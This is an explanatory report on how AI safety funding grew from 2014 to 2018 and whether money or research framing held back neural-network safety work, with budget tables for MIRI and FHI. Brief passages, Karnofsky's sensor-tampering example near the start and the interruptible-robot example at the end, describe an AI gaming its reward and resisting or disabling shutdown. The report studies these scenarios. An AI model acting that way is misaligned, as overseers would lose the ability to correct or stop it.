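# Funding for AI safety before and after Open Philanthropy's entry around 2016

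## The question and the overall sums, 2014 to 2017

AI safety is research meant to ensure that AI systems, especially very capable future ones, do what people intend and do not cause disasters. The field was tiny for years. In 2014 two institutes did almost all of the work, and together they spent less than $2 million that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. Over the next four years the field gained a $7 million round of research grants, university centres, safety teams inside AI companies and a wealthy funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and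 Cari Tuna.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, explained the worry using a program built by the AI company DeepMind. The program had learned to play Atari games by choosing controller moves that raised its score. A far more capable system of the same type, with access to the real world, might find that it could score higher by tampering with the sensor that reports the score, then keeping anyone from switching it off or changing it back. That would correctly solve the problem its designers had set, but it would not be what they wanted. Testing might not reveal the problem, because only a sophisticated system with plenty of real-world data could find this strategy.

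DeepMind's player used deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Training, rather than hand-written rules, determines what it does, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units, often millions of them, until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. In 2012 a deep network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years deep learning was the dominant approach to AI.

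Yet the people most worried about AI hardly worked on neural networks. MIRI studied mathematics and logic, and FHI studied long-range strategy. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff observed that dedicated researchers gave AI safety very little attention, and that very little of this attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. This changed around 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read paper, described safety problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. In this report's counts, neural-network safety work means research that trains or tests neural networks to study a safety question. This excludes theorems about ideal reasoners and projects that train networks only to make them more accurate.

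### Framing or small budgets

One explanation for the delay is framing, meaning a group's theoretical picture of what advanced AI will be like. MIRI and FHI mainly pictured an ideal agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes such an agent as one that identifies possible actions, uses a model of the world to estimate their consequences, scores those consequences and picks an action with the highest or nearly the highest score. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a factory AI that converts the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Someone who expects advanced AI to look like this has good reason to begin with the mathematics of goals and decisions. The image classifiers of 2013 had no goals in that sense, so experiments on them would have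 seemed irrelevant.

The other explanation is that the budgets were too small. Experiments on neural networks require computers and people trained in machine learning, whom technology companies were hiring at high salaries. At $300,000 a year for one company researcher, including overheads and computing, the whole field's spending in 2014 would have paid for fewer than six people. On this account, MIRI and FHI kept to theoretical work because they could not afford experiments.

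To tell whether money or framing held the work back, we need to find the binding constraint, the one shortage whose removal would have produced more of the work when removing others would not. If MIRI would have spent an extra $500,000 in 2013 on neural-network experiments, money was the binding constraint. If it would have hired two more mathematicians, the constraint was framing.

A shortage of people may also have limited the field. In 2016 Karnofsky reported little overlap between the staff of the safety organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research, and thought that academic culture gave leading researchers little incentive to take up the subject. He also saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning grants his staff could investigate and recommend without much work. Senior staff time was scarcer for Open Philanthropy than money. A year earlier, its staff had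 judged that the good proposals in one grant round were worth more than the money available to fund them. Both judgements can be true, because money can run short for academics who already want to do the work while a funder struggles to find anyone else to pay.

People still disagree about whether AI safety is limited more by money or by talent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) proposes a test: would the field gain more from one additional talented researcher, or from that researcher's salary, say $100,000? The money is more useful if good candidates are plentiful, since it can hire one, but it sits unspent if they are rare. McAleese notes that the two shortages reinforce each other, since money pays for training programmes and promising researchers attract donors, and he concludes that funding, talent and leadership all limit the field to some extent.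 If that was also true in 2014, no single constraint was binding, and it is unclear how much of the delay was due to a lack of money.

The explanations predict different results once money arrives. If small budgets were the obstacle, MIRI and FHI should have turned towards neural networks as their budgets grew. If framing was the obstacle, they should have used the extra money for more of the same work, and neural-network safety work should have appeared where the money went to people with a different outlook. Growth at a new centre is weaker evidence, because a funder who picks new people changes the outlook and the budget at the same time. Neural networks were also improving quickly throughout, and some researchers would have begun testing their safety without a special grant.

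Timing alone won't settle the question either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a catalogue of 323 events and 129 actors from 2005 to June 2026, concludes that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. A rise in both between 2014 and 2017 is therefore weak evidence until it is clear who received the money and when they used it.

### When Open Philanthropy entered

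Open Philanthropy entered the field over about a year and a half, so "around 2016" is fair shorthand. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, ranked the global catastrophes it might help to prevent. It put biosecurity first and risks from AI in the second rank, along with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The staff thought AI risk highly important but were cautious because few researchers or organisations worked on it. Elon Musk had also just promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-area nonprofit, and his gift might leave little for anyone else to fund.

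The first grant, of $1,186,000, went to that same FLI programme and added to a grant round already begun with Musk's money. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the grant to August 2015.

On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. He expected the subject to receive more senior staff time than any other focus area, but was unsure whether there would be any very large grants in 2016.

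In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. On 29 August the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had awarded it $5,555,550 over five years to launch at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.

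The result depends on the starting date, because starting in March 2015 means crediting Open Philanthropy with growth that others funded.

### Farquhar's yearly totals

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Seb Farquhar, 2017) gives the best estimates of the whole field's spending in these years. It first appeared in February 2017 on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity.

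| Year | Spending on AI safety | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grew; companies began to employ safety researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | FLI's grantees started work; companies hired more |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres opened; older groups and companies expanded |

The 2014 total includes only $0.95 million for MIRI and $0.80 million for FHI. GiveWell's August 2015 overview put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million, which fits these figures reasonably well. The field's average approach to AI in 2014 was therefore the average of two groups' approaches, and a decision by either group could have changed it.

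Spending nearly doubled in 2015, before Open Philanthropy's money could have had much effect. The rise in MIRI's spending from $0.95 million to $1.65 million accounts for nearly half of the increase, and the first researchers at companies account for about as much. The remaining $130,000 went to a new strategy centre attached to FHI. Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the centre through FLI. Spending doubled again in 2016, and the new grants contributed more to that increase. FLI's grantees spent roughly $1.8 million that year, over half of the $3.28 million increase.

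Farquhar built these totals from the budgets of organisations and projects that explicitly worked on reducing the risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a group worked on this only part of the time, he estimated the relevant share of its budget from its list of projects. Four of his choices affect how to interpret the totals.

Farquhar tried to count money in the year when the work happened, because recipients often spend a grant one to four years after the funder awards it. Awards and spending differed widely in this period. FLI chose its grantees in 2015, but universities take months to process a grant, so Farquhar assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. If he had counted the whole $7 million round in 2015, that year's total would have been about $10 million, most of it unspent. The Berkeley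 centre's $5,555,550 award averages $1.1 million a year over five years, but Farquhar estimates that the centre spent about $50,000 in 2016 and forecasts $500,000 for 2017, because a new centre needs time to hire.

Musk's donation also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years. FLI issued its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan research and hiring. Open Philanthropy later found that many of the FLI projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. A $180,000 award on these terms is much less useful for starting a laboratory than it sounds.

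Farquhar's second choice was to estimate the cost of company researchers at $300,000 each. He calls this a very loose approximation, based on conversations about how much of their time individual researchers gave to safety. Company teams make up about $1.6 million of the 2016 total, so halving or doubling the figure would change that year's total to $5.8 million or $8.2 million. The totals for 2015 would shift in proportion, and spending would still have roughly doubled. However, the company figures distort the link between money and work. Several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during these years, and Farquhar thinks such a move could raise a person's cost in his totals about tenfold with no matching rise in output. He acknowledges that a researcher might also become ten times more valuable at DeepMind.

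The third choice matters most for the puzzle about deep learning. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification (proving that a system meets its specification), control and transparency, unless the researchers themselves, or others in the field, regarded the project as AI safety. He did this because relevance is hard to judge and budgets are hard to find. A professor studying why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures would normally not be counted. The totals therefore describe people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They understate how much research on unreliable neural networks existed, and they may exaggerate how suddenly it began, because some academics entered the count only when a safety grant gave their work a new label. After watching the FLI projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had a similar worry that some researchers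 mentioned safety in their proposals but were continuing work they would have done anyway.

The fourth choice concerns money that passed through several organisations. Farquhar tried to count it only once, which is why the Oxford strategy centre appears under FHI and not under FLI. He warns that he may not always have avoided double counting.

Farquhar's forecast for 2017 is the least reliable of his figures, as he acknowledges, because he guessed how fast the new centres would hire without asking them. McAleese later gave the 2017 total as about $9 million, but that figure is based on Farquhar's work and is not an independent estimate. Part of the gap between it and Farquhar's $10.5 million probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Farquhar had no 2017 budget for it, so he assumed $1 million and included that sum only in the charts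 that show the higher total. Without it, the forecast is $9.5 million. The forecast also assumes that OpenAI's safety spending stayed flat, with no allowance for the $30 million grant of 2017. A total compiled afterwards would probably have been different, though how much of the grant paid for safety research is a separate question.

For scale, philanthropies, governments and company grant programmes put about $111 million into AI safety in 2024. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the running total published by the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June 2026.

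Nearly all of the $6.56 million in Farquhar's 2016 total came from MIRI, FHI, the FLI grants, the new Berkeley centre and the company teams. Open Philanthropy's grants to machine learning professors began in 2017. A yearly total doesn't show whether any of this money turned into neural-network safety work, so the questions for each case are how much money there was, when the recipients spent it, what it bought, and how much of that was neural-network safety work.

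## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's budget and its machine learning agenda

MIRI is a good test case for the small-budget explanation because it worked on AI safety for years before the new funding arrived, its accounts are public, and its yearly income rose about fivefold between 2014 and 2017.

### From the Singularity Institute to 2015

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to a history edited by Leo (2022) for the Effective Altruism Forum. At first they wanted to build advanced AI themselves. On tax forms they gave the institute's purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and they began accepting donations in April 2001 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky came to see that greater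 intelligence would not bring greater morality, and the institute turned to safety around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mainly tried to build a community of people who took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and they also co-hosted a conference series, the Singularity Summit.

The news organisation ProPublica keeps a database of the yearly accounts that American charities file with the tax authority. Its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives MIRI's financial figures from 2010 onwards.

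| Year | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |

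In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to full-time technical research, and its spending fell by almost half. Its filing for that year lists about $301,000 in pay for the entire staff, which is what Farquhar assumed a single company researcher cost. Yudkowsky earned $103,120 in 2014. These salaries are the best evidence in MIRI's accounts for the small-budget explanation, because MIRI had little chance of hiring deep learning specialists away from Google at that pay.

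In 2013, MIRI took in more than twice what it spent, partly because Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network, gave it about $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's cryptocurrency. The gift made up a third of that year's donations, and *CoinDesk*'s report, *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (2014), called it the largest single contribution in the institute's history.

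McCaleb's gift roughly shows what MIRI would do with an extra $500,000. MIRI saved most of the year's surplus, then raised its spending by about $250,000 in 2014 and $700,000 in 2015. Most of the increase went to agent foundations, its mathematical research programme on how an ideal reasoning agent should work, which it set out in an agenda in late 2014. The evidence is imperfect because MIRI did not convert the XRP into dollars straight away, and it lost $129,000 on asset sales in 2014, perhaps because the currency had fallen. A charity that depends on unpredictable gifts also has good reason to save. Still, the surplus would have covered one engineer and some hardware for several years, and MIRI chose to fund mathematicians instead.

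Individuals supplied about nine-tenths of MIRI's income in 2015. Soares (2015), MIRI's new executive director, reported $631,957 from 263 donors in the summer fundraiser alone. Grants brought in $167,000, some of it from a three-year FLI award of $250,000 that Bensinger (2015) had announced in *July 2015 Newsletter*.

By the autumn of 2016 this money supported seven research staff and seven research contractors, two of whom were interns. MIRI expected to spend about $1.75 million that year and hoped to grow to between 13 and 17 research staff on $3 million to $4 million a year. Its 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its basic target of $750,000, and donors made up the difference in November and December. MIRI still described itself as fairly short of funds that December. It spent less than it had budgeted for 2016 because it took on fewer researchers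 than planned.

### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI needed a large funder to grow faster, but its research was difficult to judge. The staff worked outside academia on questions that often belonged to no established subfield, so few people had the background to evaluate the results. Open Philanthropy put unusual effort into its evaluation for a grant of this size. MIRI sent it the five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional hire might contribute.

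Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or compute. An example is estimating the probability that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 before anyone has computed it. The fifth result concerned computer systems that reason about computations like their own. All five were theoretical, and none involved training a neural network.

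Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on the review. Two of them read each of the four papers that existed in written form. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, served as outside reviewers. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the remaining result, logical induction, temporarily confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

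The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own logic. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Summarizing its advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The prediction is therefore a weak defence of the work, but it also implies that the reviewers couldn't easily tell good work from bad.

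The judgement about relevance had more effect on the funding. Most of the advisers doubted that solving the problems in the agent foundations agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought that solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

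Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. The staff thought they could defend any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose one that they felt would signal their attitude most accurately. They gave something partly because they were unsure of their own verdict, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. They also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals when very few others did, and felt that MIRI's senior staff deserved some payment for the time they had spent on the review.

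MIRI's framing cost it up to $1 million a year, more than half of what it spent in 2016. Part of the reduction was due to doubts about the quality of the papers, and part to Open Philanthropy's worry about appearing to endorse MIRI. A sudden switch to neural networks probably wouldn't have won MIRI the larger sum either. Open Philanthropy's staff saw very little hands-on machine learning experience at MIRI, apart from one recent hire, Jessica Taylor, and weren't confident that it would add much in a field where others had more practice.

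All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which called for experimental work, so they were unlikely to rank MIRI's mathematics above such work.

### MIRI's reply and its other donors

MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable. It objected mainly to their view that two of the papers on logical uncertainty were unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere. MIRI replied that these papers had led directly to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims well before anyone can prove them. The outside reviewers hadn't seen this result. MIRI conceded that its explanations might be weak, or that readers might be unable to judge the earlier papers' importance from the text alone.

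A harsher critic, commenting under MIRI's fundraising post, argued that Open Philanthropy had mostly funded MIRI for reasons unrelated to its research, and that an organisation spending $2 million a year needed better evidence than assurances that long enough conversations would persuade experts. The commenter lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable.

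Yet Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, recommended MIRI to individual donors that winter. So did Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician who gave his own annual donation to MIRI in 2016. Cotton-Barratt remained unconvinced that the agent foundations agenda was what AI safety needed, but no other agenda convinced him either. He thought the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was unfair because, in a new field, much of the work is turning a vague worry into a precise technical problem, and the solution may be easy afterwards.

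Cotton-Barratt's other reason was that research connected to mainstream machine learning was growing quickly and lacked people more than funds. MIRI, by contrast, had candidates to hire and had just missed its fundraising target. Cotton-Barratt guessed that this made a donation to MIRI between 5 and 20 times as useful, relative to a researcher's time, as a donation to other technical safety work. MIRI also would not take many people away from machine learning, since its researchers often had a different background. This is a sensible argument for funding MIRI, but it relies on MIRI continuing to do theoretical work that others did not.

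### The machine learning agenda

MIRI tried to broaden its research before the review ended. On 4 May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a programme on a question it had previously left open: what if techniques similar to present-day machine learning succeed in creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason roughly as broadly as people? Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year.

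The programme covered eight problems. One was how a classifier could recognise cases that its training examples leave ambiguous. If every training picture with a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without one shows a sunny day, the classifier could have learned to detect either tanks or weather. A good system would recognise this and check with its operators when shown a tank in sunshine. Another problem was how a system that learns from 100 burritos could make more of them without drifting towards odd cases, such as tiny burritos that are cheap to produce. A third, "mild optimisation", was how to make a capable system stop once it has achieved a goal well enough.

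Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out the full agenda in July in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI said it would split its research time about equally between this agenda and agent foundations. It added that *Concrete Problems* overlapped with the agenda but concentrated on experiments with existing systems, while MIRI was more interested in systems that did not exist yet.

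In May, MIRI had described the programme as mainly an effort to improve high-level theoretical understanding, and hoped that the programme's closer connection to mainstream AI would make collaboration easier. A proof about when a classifier should ask for help is useful machine learning research, but it doesn't involve training a network. Even if the agenda had flourished, only part of its output would have counted as neural-network safety work.

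The agenda also assumed a scenario that MIRI's researchers considered unfavourable. In a discussion under Soares's *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, one of them explained that the agenda assumed AGI might arrive soon and might be built on techniques not much more principled than deep learning. The researcher was somewhat optimistic that good outcomes were possible even then, but MIRI still preferred to find better-understood foundations for AI.

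### Why it faded

The public output was small and included no experiments on neural networks. It consisted of the agenda itself, a talk by Taylor that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, and a research workshop in 2017.

MIRI rated its progress on the machine learning agenda as low almost from the start. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it scored each of its research areas from 1, "limited", to 5, "sizable". Most of the machine learning agenda fell under two of these areas, error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had predicted a 3 for each in 2016 but gave itself a 1 and a 2. It gave logical uncertainty a 5. For 2017, it expected a 1 in both machine learning areas, according to predictions that Soares recorded in March.

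The same update makes this harder to explain by outlook alone. MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought and was more likely to share features with present-day machine learning. The agenda was meant for that scenario, so their change of view should have strengthened the case for it. MIRI did advertise for software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and it had a joint research project with DeepMind. But it also moved towards new exploratory work that it planned to keep private at least until late 2017.

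MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the departure of Taylor and LaVictoire and the arrival of four full-time researchers, and said that research priorities had shifted somewhat as a result. Open Philanthropy had considered Taylor the only staff member with real machine learning experience. At least two of the new researchers, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, were already working on logic, decision theory and induction.

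MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirms both reasons. MIRI still considered the problems highly important but found them "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, and the researchers working on them had left on good terms for other projects. The review doesn't mention a shortage of money. The departures were the largest reason that MIRI spent less than it had projected in 2017, just under $2.1 million by its own count against an estimate of $2.25 million. Open Philanthropy may have done some harm earlier by refusing the larger grant in 2016. If MIRI had divided four to six extra researchers as it divided its time, two or three would have joined the agenda, and a team of five or six might have survived two departures. But the low scores suggest that MIRI's leaders would have moved those people to other work as well.

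### The money of 2017

MIRI raised $5.85 million from 745 people and organisations in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. Cryptocurrency prices were rising sharply, and gifts in cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the year's donations. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, gave $764,970. In 2021 the anonymous investor made a far larger gift, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million, according to *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI's framing of its work reduced its funding from Open Philanthropy, but donors like these knew of that framing and supported MIRI anyway.

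In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI, awarding it $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). MIRI received the first $1.25 million that year, close to the yearly sum that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. The grant came a year before the planned reassessment.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase, which was unrelated to the machine learning agenda. First, a highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and no one of comparable standing had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's research before. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about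 half of MIRI's budget. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it saw a stronger case than before that the work might turn out to be extremely valuable.

Taylor and LaVictoire had left by July and the grant came in October, so Open Philanthropy's money was too late to save the existing agenda. It could only have paid for a new team, which MIRI had the means to recruit. That December, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was generally happy to pay excellent research applicants whatever salary they needed. It wanted exceptional software engineers, particularly those with machine learning experience, and planned to hire about ten research staff over two years.

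### What the larger budget bought

The money did change MIRI's staffing and spending. Its first engineering hires were Jesse Liptrap, formerly of Google, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search company. Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun joined as engineers in 2018, and MIRI (2018) also reported $1.7 million in large gifts and grants that year. Spending reached $3.66 million in 2018 and $6.05 million in 2019, well above the $2.8 million and $3.5 million that MIRI had forecast to its donors in December 2017. Open Philanthropy continued to pay for part of this. In February 2019 it awarded a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), though MIRI's own announcement put the grant at $2,112,500.

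The small-budget explanation is partly right, because MIRI did become more experimental with more money, and its engineers wrote software for experiments. But *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described a programme that was still mostly about ideal foundations. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of connection strengths by which nearly all neural networks learn, and they wanted it to be transparent from the start. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Soares thought that people who weren't excited by logical induction would probably not like the new work either. He wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks" because he thought even large improvements in the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque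 to make safe.

Salaries are the clearest evidence that cost was no longer the obstacle. According to ProPublica, MIRI paid Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, $428,513 in 2019. That is well above Farquhar's figure for a company researcher. MIRI could now afford the kind of person it had been unable to hire in 2013, and it hired a specialist in the tools of its own approach.

It is impossible to be sure how much neural-network safety work MIRI did in these years, because in 2018 it began keeping most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Some of the unpublished experiments may have involved neural networks. More money helped make the secrecy possible. Soares listed harder fundraising among the policy's drawbacks, and said such drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier. Funding had since become less of a constraint.

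In 2019 and 2020 MIRI spent $13.8 million, more than Farquhar's total for the whole field from 2014 to 2016. MIRI later described 2017 to 2020 as its engineering-heavy period. Its reviews and updates for 2017 and 2018 list no published experiments on neural networks.

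## The Future of Humanity Institute's budget

FHI was the other institute in Farquhar's total for 2014. Unlike MIRI, it had few loyal donors and relied mostly on academic grants, so its funders strongly influenced what the staff studied.

### Who paid for FHI

FHI began as a three-year project, initially funded by the technology writer James Martin through an interdisciplinary school at Oxford that now bears his name. The money paid for only a few people. Bostrom looked for "brainpower especially", according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and for people willing to work on questions that had no settled method. One early hire, Anders Sandberg, later wrote the institute's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which gives the main sums.

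| Funder | Amount | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Starting and running the institute |
| Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change and its effects on society |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | The danger of insurers all relying on the same risk models |
| Private individuals | £0.76m | Before 2016 | Various |
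| FLI | $1.8m | 2015 | An AI policy centre and two smaller projects |
| European Research Council | €2m | After 2014 | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | Reserves and new staff |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 | Training, biosecurity and AI governance |

The first four rows add up to about £4.2 million, less than £400,000 a year between 2006 and 2016. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They sometimes wrote papers on less relevant subjects to bring in money, and their first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg quotes an online comment that FHI, without enough unrestricted donations, had to seek academic grants and do the work they funded.

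A small budget held FHI back, but the work its staff would have preferred was not experimental. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers while it was still poor. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, joined in 2011, and Daniel Dewey, later Open Philanthropy's programme officer, joined in 2012. In its technical papers from this period, the institute studied how to isolate an AI that only answers questions, and how to make an agent indifferent to changes in its own goals. These questions concerned idealised agents, so studying them did not require training a neural network.

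FHI's place in the university also limited whom it could hire. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. Sandberg recalls that the panels favoured candidates whose work other academics would recognise, and that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was outside philosophy. Even with enough money, FHI would therefore have struggled to hire a machine learning professor.

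Farquhar kept his 2014 estimate of $0.80 million for FHI unchanged for 2015, and classed all of it as strategy. The figure is plausible, since the Martin School's second grant and a £225,000 supplement from a private donor come to £475,000 a year if spread evenly, or about $780,000 at 2014 exchange rates. But his estimate probably slightly overstates AI safety spending, because the same grant supported Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation.

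### The policy centre and Open Philanthropy's grants

After *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, FHI's income rose sharply. In FLI's 2015 grant round, it received $1.5 million for a joint centre with Cambridge University, the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. This was the biggest grant in the round, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) summarises the proposal, which was for a centre to develop policies that governments and industry leaders could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI. Five-sixths of FHI's money from FLI therefore went to strategy. The rest went to Owen Cotton-Barratt, for a model of which safety research to fund first, and to Owain Evans, for the only technical project of the three.

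Later in 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for another centre on the future of AI. The centre was based in Cambridge and FHI was one of several partners (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015), so only part of this money can have reached FHI.

Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to FHI, of £1,620,452, in March 2017. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into its reserves, which stood at £327,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI took in and spent about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly. With a year's money in the bank, it could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application. The remainder was for junior staff, and the grant also covered an earlier award to hire Piers Millett,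 a biosecurity specialist.

Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant output and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He worried that junior researchers had little supervision. He considered FHI's technical skill in machine learning "somewhat limited", though he was pleased that some recent hires had a background in it. Those hires had arrived before the grant, so they weren't a result of it.

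In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a second, much larger grant of up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. That is about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's annual rate of spending in early 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists the largest parts: a training programme for young researchers under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity, and research on AI governance, or how governments and companies should manage the technology. FHI's governance team eventually became its largest. The staff had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough if companies and governments deployed AI carelessly.

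Neither Open Philanthropy nor FHI seems to have wanted this money to pay for neural-network experiments. That was reasonable, because by 2018 Open Philanthropy was already funding machine learning professors directly, and few groups had FHI's record on strategy. The grants are still evidence against the small-budget explanation, since FHI's largest and least restricted income mostly paid for more of what it already did well.

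### A theorem about the off switch

FHI produced technical work in these years, partly to persuade sceptical AI researchers that this was a real scientific subject. The best-known example, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), was a collaboration with DeepMind on how to stop a learning agent from resisting being switched off.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outdoors therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted. The robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, and a more capable agent might learn to disable the off switch for the same reason.

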